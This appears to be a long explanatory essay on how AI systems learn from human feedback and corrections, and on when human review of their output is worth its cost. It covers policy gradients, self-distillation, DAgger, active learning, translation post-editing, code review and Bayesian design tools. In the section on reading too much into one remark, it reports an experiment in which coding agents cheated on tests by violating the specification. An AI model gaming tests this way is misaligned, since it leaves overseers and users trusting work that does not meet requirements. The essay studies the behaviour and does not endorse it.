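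direction of update = average of [reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)]

The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how to change that weight to make the action more probable. The update multiplies the gradient by the reward, so a positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the other way.

Suppose the model shows a suggestion in half of 100 similar situations. If programmers accept 40% of those 50 suggestions, the 20 acceptances contribute +15 and the 30 rejections −7.5. The total is +7.5, so the update makes the model more likely to show a suggestion. If they accept only 20%, the total is 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so the update makes the model less likely to show one. The calculation doesn't require an explicit estimate of p.

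The average has to cover actions chosen by the current model, so the method needs on-policy data, meaning feedback on outputs from the same version that is being trained. After an update, the model shows different suggestions, and in different places, than it did before. The existing log records how programmers reacted to the old model's choices, so it no longer gives the right average. Cursor therefore has to release the updated model and collect new reactions before it can compute the next step. When Jackson and colleagues wrote their account, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

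The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions.

However, users don't react when the model shows them nothing. If the model starts showing too little in some situation, it will therefore collect very little evidence that it should show more.

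### Learning from the next message

A user's complaint to a chatbot gives the developer neither a corrected answer nor a reward. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write the corrected answer, with mixed results. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the complaint without writing a new answer. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate how it behaves when given extra information.

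In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The training program takes the original answer and computes the probability of each token twice, once with the request alone and once with the complaint added to the input. The difference for token i is its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

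Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y is the answer and o is the user's next message. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.03 once the user's complaint was added to its input. The advantage is about −3, so training makes the comma less likely. The word "YES" keeps its probability or gains some. The update works like Cursor's policy gradient, except that each token gets its own advantage instead of sharing one reward.

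If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets of probabilities should be nearly the same. In one test, the user asked for a project email and then asked what 27 × 4 is, and the advantages stayed close to zero throughout the email. The method can therefore ignore many messages that aren't feedback without anyone sorting them first.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which gave about 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up message. Qwen3-8B improved on every main test. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its IFEval score from 83.9 to 85.0. The IFEval gain is small, but it doesn't depend on an AI judge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding requests. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the model is good at interpreting a user's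 complaint.

Those conversations came from a collection already filtered for signs of feedback. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the difficult requests. The assistants' answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than from Qwen3-8B, so the training was not on-policy and followed the formula only approximately.

The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person, using a simulated user who preferred short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. Such quick learning could be a problem if the user is malicious. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

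### Keeping a preference in its place

Li and colleagues got worse results when they tried this kind of self-distillation on a different set of 15,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 82.6 to 79.8, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5 to 41.8. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues were testing self-distillation as a competitor to their own method and trained only a small set of added weights. Still, the results show that the gains depend on the data and the set-up.

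Part of the difficulty, in Li and colleagues' view, is that one message often contains several kinds of feedback. In their illustration, a user corrects a fact, points out a length limit, suggests a kitchen analogy and asks for an unrelated poem. Their method, SLIFT, has the model split the message into separate points and sort each one by asking whether a fully valid answer to the original request could do without it:

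- *Fix*: every valid answer needs it, as with the corrected fact and the length limit.
- *Spec*: it is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could leave it out, as with the analogy. "Dear Ms Okafor" would probably belong here, since an email to a client can be correct without a formal greeting.
- *Null*: it gives no reliable guidance for the original request, as with the poem.

SLIFT then trains two *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. One adapter learns the fixes by self-distillation, so they become part of the model's default behaviour. An extra loss term penalises departures from how the original model would have continued the same text. The other adapter learns from the optional refinements. It takes a new request and the first adapter's answer as input, and outputs either "keep", or "apply" with brief revision instructions. Its input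 doesn't include the old feedback, so it has to predict from the new request whether a similar refinement would suit that request.

In the real conversations, the model labelled about 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as null. Training on whole messages could therefore turn many passing preferences into general behaviour.

Qwen3-8B's MemoryBench average rose from 49.2 to 55.9 with SLIFT. After training on the real conversations, its IFEval score rose from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The gain on MemoryBench was probably larger partly because its users are simulated. An AI annotator judged 97% of the simulated users' first responses fully usable as feedback, compared with 50% of those from real people.

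Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On a second model, Ministral 3 14B, sending fixes and refinements through the same adapter lowered the MemoryBench average from 53.2 to 51.1. Leaving out the training examples whose answer was "keep" hurt instruction-following much more, lowering the IFEval score from 69.7 to 57.6. Without these examples, the second adapter revised too often and could spoil answers that already met the instructions. The full system changed at most 18% of the answers in any test.

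Sorting the feedback is error-prone. A separate AI judge agreed with about 84% of the labels on the real conversations, so roughly one piece of feedback in six may have gone to the wrong place.

### Taking the wheel

When a driver takes over from a self-driving car, the correction is a series of actions. The simplest way to learn from a driver is to record the position of the car and the driver's action at each moment, and fine-tune the model on the recordings. But a good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer away from it. If the model drifts, it enters situations that its training did not cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

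The effect gets worse on longer drives. Suppose a drive has T steps, and in situations from the recordings the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. Adding up over all the steps gives at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with T². Doubling the length of the drive can roughly quadruple the number of mistakes.

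Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a first model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model drive, at first sharing control with the expert if necessary, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

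The model now learns from the situations its own driving leads to, including near misses. If it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in those situations, it makes about εT mistakes in a drive of T steps. If each mistake puts the car off course for at most u steps, the car spends at most about uεT steps off course, which grows in proportion to T. For a drive of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the first bound is about 500 steps and this one is u steps. In a racing game, Ross and colleagues' model stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger, whereas more recordings of the expert's own driving brought no improvement.

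The linear bound applies only to the best model from a sufficiently long series of rounds, and ε may be larger than before because the collected situations are harder. The bound also depends on the car being able to recover from a mistake. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as the rest of the drive and the advantage disappears.

DAgger is also awkward for people, who have to name the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the person takes control whenever they see the need, and the system learns from what they do until they hand control back. This is closer to how safety drivers work, and the corrections still start from situations that the model's own driving led to. But drivers correct only the problems they notice. If a car drifts for three seconds before the driver reacts, the recording of the correction shows how to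 recover from the drift but not how to avoid it. Treating those three seconds as approved driving would train the model to drift.

### Forgetting

The same weights serve many tasks, so training on one kind of correction can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. The damage depends partly on where the training text comes from. In one of the text games, Dong and colleagues compared two ways of training the lessons into a small model. In one, the model wrote its own answers, and training moved their probabilities closer to those of a copy that could read the lessons. In the other, the model imitated answers written by that copy. Training on its own answers led to better play than imitation and left its IFEval score nearly unchanged, while imitation steadily lowered the score. One likely reason is that a model's own answers are already probable, so training on them requires smaller changes.

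Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, teaching it three preferences in turn with 500 simulated interactions for each. The earlier preferences remained strong while the model learned the later ones. However, the three preferences were compatible with one another, and a widely used product collects far more than 1,500 interactions.

### Reading too much into one remark

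A correction such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" should not affect a birthday message to a friend. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested 100 such corrections on a model with seven billion weights. They measured how much better the model followed each correction where it applied, and how much the model's answers changed where the correction was irrelevant. A perfect method would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

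| Method | Follows the remark where it applies | Changes other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remark added to the input | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Adding the remark to the input made the model follow it best, but also changed many unrelated answers. DPO alone did worse on both measures. C3PO, the researchers' own method, uses GPT-4 to write some requests to which the remark applies and others to which it only seems to apply. It then uses DPO to train the model on revised answers to the first group, and trains it to keep its original answers to the second group and to a set of unrelated requests.

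The model in these tests is small and old, but the problem also occurs in newer models, as the notes about skipping confirmation show. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that were out of date, and wrote notes about the work. The researchers then gave them coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by violating the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of the tasks without the notes and 74% with them. The rate for the more capable Claude Fable 5 hardly changed, from 18% to 19%.

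### Taking a correction back

A user can correct a note by deleting it, but adding a newer one may not be enough. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases where an outdated memory still influenced the answer after the agent had recognised the newer one. Paperless-ngx retrains on the current archive, so a clerk who corrects a wrong tag also removes it from the next round of training.

Fine-tuning a large model is harder to reverse, because each update changes many weights a little and later updates change them again. The developer can instead train the model in the opposite direction. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly adopted the new ones. But this requires new feedback that contradicts the old, and it works only for faults someone has noticed.

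Separate adapters might make it easier to withdraw a correction. Stephan and colleagues trained one adapter for each remark. When they added two adapters together, the model followed both remarks almost as well as it had followed each one alone. A developer could in principle leave out the adapter for a mistaken correction, but the experiment only tested adding adapters.

Otherwise the developer has to go back to a version from before the bad update and repeat the later training without that update. For a product like Tab, a fault discovered a day later could have entered a dozen updates earlier. Repeating those updates would not fully remove the fault, because the programmers were by then reacting to suggestions from a model that already had it.

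## Which cases should people be asked about, and what does their time buy?

Every correction takes somebody's time, and few offices can check everything a model produces. Picking cases at random wastes much of that time when the useful ones are rare. *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a model meant to recognise book reviews on the web. If one page in 10,000 is a book review and the model needs about 1,000 examples, people would have to label around ten million random pages.

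In *active learning*, the model chooses which cases a person labels. In Simard and colleagues' system, the user finds the first few book reviews with a text search. The system trains a model on them, scores the remaining pages, and shows the user pages that the model is more likely to get wrong. The model's guess is already filled in for each page, so the user only has to correct the wrong guesses.

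In the best case, choosing which examples people label greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a firm requires a second signature on invoices above a certain amount, and a model must learn that amount from labelled examples. With a million invoices sorted by size, a person can label the middle one, then the middle one of whichever half contains the limit, and repeat until the limit is found. Few real problems are this simple, but for a problem of this kind, Dasgupta calculates in *Two faces of active learning* that about 20 labels are enough, where random choice would need a million.

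### Choosing by uncertainty

Most systems ask about the cases where the model is least certain. A model that sorts documents gives each category a probability. If P₁ is the highest of these and P₂ the second highest, the system can rank the documents in several ways:

- Least confidence: pick the document with the largest 1 − P₁.
- Margin: pick the one with the smallest P₁ − P₂.
- Entropy: pick the one with the largest −Σ P log P, where Σ sums over all the categories. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly.
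- Disagreement: train several models, have each vote for a category, and pick the document with the most divided vote. One measure is −Σ (V/N) log(V/N), where V is the number of votes for a category and N is the number of models.

These rules can lead to different choices, as two made-up documents show.

| | Invoice | Contract | Letter | 1 − P₁ | P₁ − P₂ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
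| Document B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

The margin rule picks document A, because the model gives "invoice" and "contract" nearly equal probabilities. Least confidence and entropy pick document B. When there are only two categories, all three formulas pick the same document. Under the disagreement rule, a document scores 0.67 if five models split three to two on its category, and zero if they all agree.

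*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 33 who described a recent project with human labellers, 28 would use active learning again, though only 67% called it effective in their project. The most common method was to choose cases by the model's uncertainty. The sample probably leans in favour of active learning, because the researchers had emailed 601 people who had written papers on it.

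The measured gains from choosing cases carefully can be modest. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) compared the margin rule with random choice on three public data sets, running each comparison 100 times. With correct labels, the margin rule raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the range from 20 to 120 labels. On the breast cancer data, the advantage peaked at 2.5 points after 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.3 points after 400, so careful choice matters most when labels are scarce.

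### Why the least certain cases can be the wrong ones

Some cases confuse a model because it cannot learn them. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on questions about images, using five models and four data sets. Many of the methods did no better than choosing questions at random. They kept choosing questions that required outside knowledge or the ability to read text in a picture, and the models failed to learn from the answers. When the researchers removed such groups of questions, active learning needed fewer labels. Newer models can read text in pictures, but an office's archive may well contain other cases a model cannot learn, such as pages too faded for anyone to read.

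A model can also be confident and wrong, and it never sends those cases to people. In an example from Dasgupta, points lie along a line in four clumps, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The model has to place a single cut-off, with "no" to the left and "yes" to the right. Its first random labels probably come from the two large clumps, so it puts the cut-off between them, in the third clump, and sends people only points near there to label. Every point in the second clump is a "yes", but the model confidently classifies them all as "no". Its error rate is 5%, when a cut-off further left would have given 2.5%, and more labels near the cut-off will not correct this.

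*When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports a similar problem with models that predict a material's formation energy. When the unfamiliar materials contained fluorine, choosing those with the most uncertain predictions did no better than choosing at random until about half of the pool was in the training data. Rescaling the uncertainty scores didn't help, because it left the materials in much the same order.

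The people who answer make mistakes too, and they probably make more of them on the cases that confuse the model. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, users of active learning named hard cases as their biggest obstacle. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes matching each case to a suitable labeller, but its method collects only one label per case, so a mistaken match puts an error straight into the training data. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) describes a method that looks for labels that are probably wrong, then requests labels for other cases from the same region. This improved results on several image collections.

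Uy tested how much such mistakes matter by flipping up to 30% of the labels, either evenly or more often on the hard cases. Concentrating the errors on hard cases cut active learning's advantage by about one point on the breast cancer data but did not clearly reduce it on the other two datasets. Even with 30% of labels flipped, active learning did at least as well on average as choosing cases at random. These errors were simulated, though, and real reviewers may all misunderstand a rule in the same way.

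Finally, a training set made up largely of borderline cases doesn't resemble the cases the model will handle. This may explain a result in Uy's third data set, where the task was to separate gamma rays from background signals in telescope readings. With 120 correct labels, active learning raised accuracy by 1.1 points. But with the threshold set to let through at most 10% of the background, the model caught 9.2 percentage points fewer of the gamma rays than one trained on random cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the worse detector.

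### When is a review worth its cost?

Active learning selects cases for people to label because the labels should improve the model. An office using the model also has to decide which of today's cases need a second look, and these may be different cases. For example, a faded cheque for a large sum is worth reviewing even if the correction won't improve the model.

Let m be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, and h the chance that the answer is wrong after a person has reviewed it. Without a review, the expected cost is m × error cost. With one, it is h × error cost + review cost. A review is therefore worthwhile if

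(m − h) × error cost > review cost

Suppose an error costs 20 units, a review costs 1, and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. A review breaks even when the model's chance of error, m, is 0.02 + 1/20 = 0.07, so the office should ask for one whenever m exceeds 7%. At 10%, a review saves 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 units, which is more than it costs. At 5%, it saves 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 units, which is less.

All of these numbers can vary from case to case. If a document is so hard that the model is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer 15%, a review saves 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit and the office breaks even. Reviewing an easier document, where the figures are 10% and 2%, saves 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 units. Ranking cases by the model's uncertainty alone would put the harder document first. If an error would cause a loss of 200 units, a review is worthwhile even when the model is wrong only 3% of the time and the reviewer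 2%, since it saves 0.01 × 200 = 2 units. A review may take a few seconds for a tag or several minutes for an annotated screen design, and the reviewers' error rate, h, may rise if they get out of practice.

An office can also use the formula to check a threshold it already has. For example, an office that uses Microsoft's AI Builder might review a "Total" field only when its confidence score is below 0.7. If the score were the true probability that the field is correct, the office would be accepting fields with up to a 30% chance of error. With reviewers wrong 2% of the time, that makes sense only if an error costs less than about 3.6 times as much as a review, which seems low for a payment. The score may not be a true probability, but the office can test this by checking whether about one in ten fields is wrong in a sample that scored around 0.9.

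The calculation leaves out the value of training. If the system learns from a correction and avoids later errors, the office can add the expected saving from those avoided errors to the left-hand side. The effect on later cases can also be negative, as the earlier fine-tuning experiments showed.

### Two hundred reviews for a thousand cases

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a month and gets 80 of them wrong, and the staff have time to review 200. If they pick cases at random, they can expect to find 200 × 0.08 = 16 errors. If they review the 200 cases the model is least certain about, and those contain 60% of the errors, they can expect to find 48. The last column uses the same costs as before and allows for reviewers being wrong 2% of the time.

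| Choice of 200 cases | Errors among them | Errors in the other 800 | Saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 64 | 40 units |
| Least certain | 48 | 32 | 680 units |

Ranking by uncertainty finds three times as many errors but still misses 32. These make up 4% of the remaining 800 cases, below the 7% threshold, so reviewing all 800 would cost more than it saved.

But 4% is an average. The model may be misreading one new supplier's invoices with complete confidence, so that 20 of the 32 missed errors are in a batch of 25 documents. Those 25 would be well worth reviewing, but ranking by uncertainty will never select them. The office's records include only the 48 errors it found, so without some other check it can't know that the ranking catches 60%.

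The remedy is to review a random sample of the confident cases as well. With 40 extra reviews a month, the staff would expect to find 1.6 errors, and in about one month in five they would find none, so a single month's sample shows little. After ten months they would have checked 400 cases and found about 16 errors, which would put the error rate at roughly 2% to 6%. Each month's sample costs about 24 units more than it saves in corrected errors, but it gives the office its only estimate of how many errors the ranking misses. The sample can also improve the training data. In Dasgupta's example, a few random labels from the second clump would have revealed that the model's cut-off was in the wrong place.

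### Using a language model as a second labeller

Another way to find errors, with fewer reviews, is to have a language model label every case too and send people only the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose the same 1,000 cases have only two possible labels, and the language model gets 100 of them wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, both models will be wrong on about eight cases. They will disagree on the 72 cases that only the first model gets wrong and the 92 that only the language model gets wrong. Reviewing these 164 cases finds 72 of the first model's 80 errors, whereas selecting cases by uncertainty found 48 with 200 reviews.

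But models often make the same mistakes. If the language model shares 40 of the 80 errors, the two disagree on only 100 cases. The staff then have fewer cases to review, but they find only 40 errors and miss the 40 that both models make. Shared errors are a realistic worry because all 26 models that Hong and colleagues tested overestimated how often users were satisfied. So the office also needs to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

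People can also correct labels that a language model has suggested, but this saved no time in the labelling experiment that Samu and colleagues describe.

Romberg and colleagues surveyed practitioners in the winter of 2024–25 and found them sceptical about replacing human labels. Only 30% thought that training data written by generative AI was a workable solution for their own tasks, and 80% expected that many problems would still need labelled examples. The survey is a poor guide to how much labelling a current model could take over, because models have improved a great deal since then and only two of its 33 projects used one with over a billion weights.

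### What translators save by editing

Translators have long corrected machine output, a practice called post-editing. Terribile analysed 90 million words that 879 translators produced in 11 language pairs over two and a half years. *Direction matters* (Sun, Wang and Jia, 2025) reports that post-editing in that study was 66% faster on average than translating from scratch, which means it took about 40% less time. The difference varied widely by language pair, with post-editing 130% faster in one and 7% slower in another.

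Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment with 31 Chinese translation students, who took about 1.8 times as long to translate from scratch as to edit a machine translation. Graders scored the edited texts about five points out of 100 higher than the from-scratch translations when the students worked into Chinese, and about the same when they worked into English. The comparison favors editing, though, because the students had already translated the same short passages from scratch two months earlier.

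Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain in ordinary office work. Their study, *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, followed four translators at a Finnish public health and social care provider in 2024. Editing GPT-4's output was 14% faster than translating from scratch. One translator worked twice as fast with the model, while the one who produced 61% of the text was 2% slower. The translators accepted only 11% of the Swedish segments without changes, and their corrections affected roughly half the words.

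Better models should save more time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or none. Translators finished 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. So the Finnish figures are probably too low for current models, though they still show how much the time saved can vary between colleagues.

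*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing editors likely errors saves time, in a study of 42 professional translators, some of whom saw those errors highlighted. No type of highlighting made editing consistently faster, even when the highlights came from changes that other professionals had made to the same text. Accurate highlights don't help much if the translator has to read the whole sentence anyway. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Editing also took longer when more of the text was highlighted, perhaps because people had more to think about.

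### Writing less code and reviewing more

Programmers now face much the same task with code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced programmers on their own open-source projects in early 2025, and tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which describes the trial, reports that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the total time. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI output, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

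That slowdown estimate is out of date. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but they are probably too low because 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

AI assistants save programmers time mainly on writing code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of programmers said they spent less time writing code. By their own estimates, reviewing was the only one of the survey's six tasks that did not take less time on average. Similarly, 84.3% of the frequent AI users surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code.

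Records of programmers' work suggest the same. A programmer or an AI agent usually submits a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which others can examine before merging it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from humans, yet programmers merged all five agents' pull requests faster than human ones.

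One reason for the speed may be that people often skipped the review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that over half of agents' pull requests in public projects once went without any review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. AI agents do a substantial part of the reviewing, so people don't necessarily read the other 88%.

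AI can shorten reviews as well as lengthen them. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut the average duration of a review by 23%. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that compulsory human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth, because agents can check code more cheaply and people find few defects that agents miss. On that view, m − h is now too small to justify the cost of a review. That may well be true of a change to a button's label, but if an error would cost 2,000 times as much as a review, the review is worth doing even if it lowers the chance of error by just one in 2,000. A team that stops reviewing altogether can also no longer measure m.

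### Whose time is it?

The tradeoff changes when AI saves one person time but takes up another's. A programmer surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious* complained that colleagues "have to spend disproportionately more time to review and correct" AI-written work. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes growing concern that generating a contribution takes much less effort than reviewing one. Projects have responded by requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result.

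Some of the burden falls on whoever changes the code next. In the *Echoes of AI* (2025) experiment, programmers with AI assistants finished a task in 30.7% less time at the median. Other programmers then developed the resulting code further without AI. They didn't clearly benefit from the first group's use of AI, and the most likely effect was a slight disadvantage, though the estimate is very uncertain.

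Users' feedback is unpaid too. If one in ten of the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's Tab model produced a visible suggestion, and programmers took one second to judge each one, they would spend about 11,000 hours a day judging suggestions. Cursor pays nothing for those hours, so its review cost is close to zero, and it gains from asking whenever users are right more often than the model. The programmers spend the time, and accept this as long as the good suggestions save them more time than the bad ones waste.

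Cheaper reviewers can also cost more overall if they make more mistakes. Suppose an office replaces reviewers who cost 1 unit per case and are wrong 2% of the time with reviewers who cost 0.25 and are wrong 8% of the time. If an error costs 20, the threshold for review rises from 7% to 0.08 + 0.25/20 = 9.25%, so fewer cases are worth sending. Pay can also affect who agrees to do the work. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between the two experiments, and believes this contributed to the bias in its later sample.

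If an employer sets pay by the average time saved, workers who save less time than average can lose income. Suppose a translation agency finds that post-editing is 66% faster on average and cuts its rate per word to 60% of the full price. A translator in the language pair where post-editing is 7% slower would then earn 44% less per hour, while one in the pair where it is 130% faster would earn 38% more.

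## What happens when designers train their own tools?

Unlike translators, who can usually point to the wrong word, designers often can't say in advance which settings they want and recognise a good result only when they see it. They also can't try every combination, because four sliders with ten positions each allow 10,000 of them. Some design tools therefore learn from a designer's reactions and propose what to try next. Researchers have measured how good the resulting designs are and whether the designers still feel the work is theirs.

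### Searching with a few sliders

Many of these tools use *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method that estimates how good untried options are and proposes the next one to test. It suits design because it can often find good settings in few tests, and every test takes up a person's time. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier projects that used it to find fonts that people read faster and game settings that hold players' interest.

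Suppose a designer is adjusting a photograph's brightness on a slider that runs from 0 to 100, and gives each version a score out of ten. The program repeats four steps:

1. Using the scores so far, it predicts a score for every position on the slider and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
2. It picks the position with the best balance of a high predicted score and high uncertainty.
3. The designer looks at the photograph with that setting and scores it.
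4. The program adds the score to its data and goes back to the first step.

The usual model for the first step is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the scores of neighbouring positions as correlated. After a single trial with score y, its prediction μ and uncertainty σ for another position are

μ = m + ρ(y − m)

σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

Here m is the score the model predicts before any trial, and s is the uncertainty of that prediction. The correlation ρ is 1 at the position the designer has tried and falls towards 0 further away. Suppose m is 5, s is 2, and the designer gives position 20 a score of 7. If ρ is 0.6 at position 40, the prediction there is 5 + 0.6 × (7 − 5) = 6.2, and the uncertainty is 2 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.6.

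For the second step, one common rule is to pick the position with the highest μ + κσ, where the developer chooses κ.

| Position | ρ | μ | σ | μ + σ | μ + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (already tried) | 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 |

With κ = 1, the program proposes position 40, fairly close to the one that did well. With κ = 3, it proposes 50, where its predictions are less certain. With κ = 0, it would keep proposing position 20. If the designer tries 40 and rates it only 4, the model lowers its predictions for nearby positions, and the next proposal will probably be somewhere else. More trials and more sliders turn the two formulas into matrix equations, but the steps stay the same.

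### Forty novices and a virtual hand

Chan and colleagues had 40 novice designers, most of them master's students, tune a technique for touching distant objects in virtual reality. Up to a distance D from the shoulder, the user's virtual hand moves exactly as the real one does. Beyond D, it runs ahead:

virtual reach = real reach + k × (real reach − D)²

The designers had to set D and k, as well as the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact. Their two goals were to reach targets quickly and not to overshoot them. When goals conflict, there may be no single best design, only a set of *Pareto-optimal* ones, meaning that no other tested design does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The optimiser proposed whichever design was likely to improve this set the most.

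Twenty participants worked alone with four sliders for up to an hour. They could try any setting informally and run a formal test of 36 targets whenever they liked. For the other 20, the optimiser selected 40 designs, the first ten at random, and participants had to run the formal test on each. At the end, each participant chose three designs from the Pareto-optimal ones. Those in the optimiser group had only 3.3 of these to choose from on average.

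| Measure | Working alone | Led by the optimiser | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Support for creativity (higher is better) | 75.3 | 65.4 | Yes |
| Expressiveness (higher is better) | 44.9 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 57.6 | 49.6 | No |

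The optimiser's designs were more accurate and more varied, but no faster to use. Participants who worked alone tried 271 designs on average, yet the 40 from the optimiser covered about one and a half times as much of the range of possible settings. Several people working alone admitted they had spent most of their time fine-tuning one idea, and one said starting afresh would be "another long investment". However, some of the optimiser's variety came from its ten random designs.

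Some of the 0.7 cm difference in accuracy may be due to extra practice rather than better designs. The participants led by the optimiser spent 78 minutes on the task, compared with 52 for the others, and touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450. Chan and colleagues then had the same people test the final designs. A fairer comparison would have new people try both groups' designs.

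### "Working for the AI"

The clearest differences in the questionnaires were that the optimiser's group felt much less in charge of the design process and much less ownership of the result. Even so, the two groups were about equally satisfied with their final designs and equally confident in them.

Interviews suggest why. Before the final choice, participants gave feedback only through how quickly and accurately they touched the targets, which made them more like test subjects than designers. One knew he wanted a smaller gap between contact and vibration but had no way to ask for it. Another had to test designs he could see would fail. A third said it "felt like working for the AI on those trials". The lower effort had much the same cause, since one participant felt relaxed "as the AI is doing the design part". Two said the AI should take responsibility for the outcome.

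The optimiser's proposals could also be confusing. Participants expected each one to improve on the last, but an optimiser will sometimes test a poor design to learn about an unexplored area. Some thought the optimiser had broken, and others blamed their own performance. Ten of the 20 participants wanted some kind of explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest telling designers whether the optimiser is exploring or refining.

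One participant did feel ownership because of the work he had put in, saying "the AI cannot go on designing without me working out those trials". Chan and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimisation can help novices when agency isn't critical. But they tested a strict version in which participants couldn't reject or adjust proposals, and that restriction may explain the loss of agency more than the method itself does.

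### Leaving the designer at the controls

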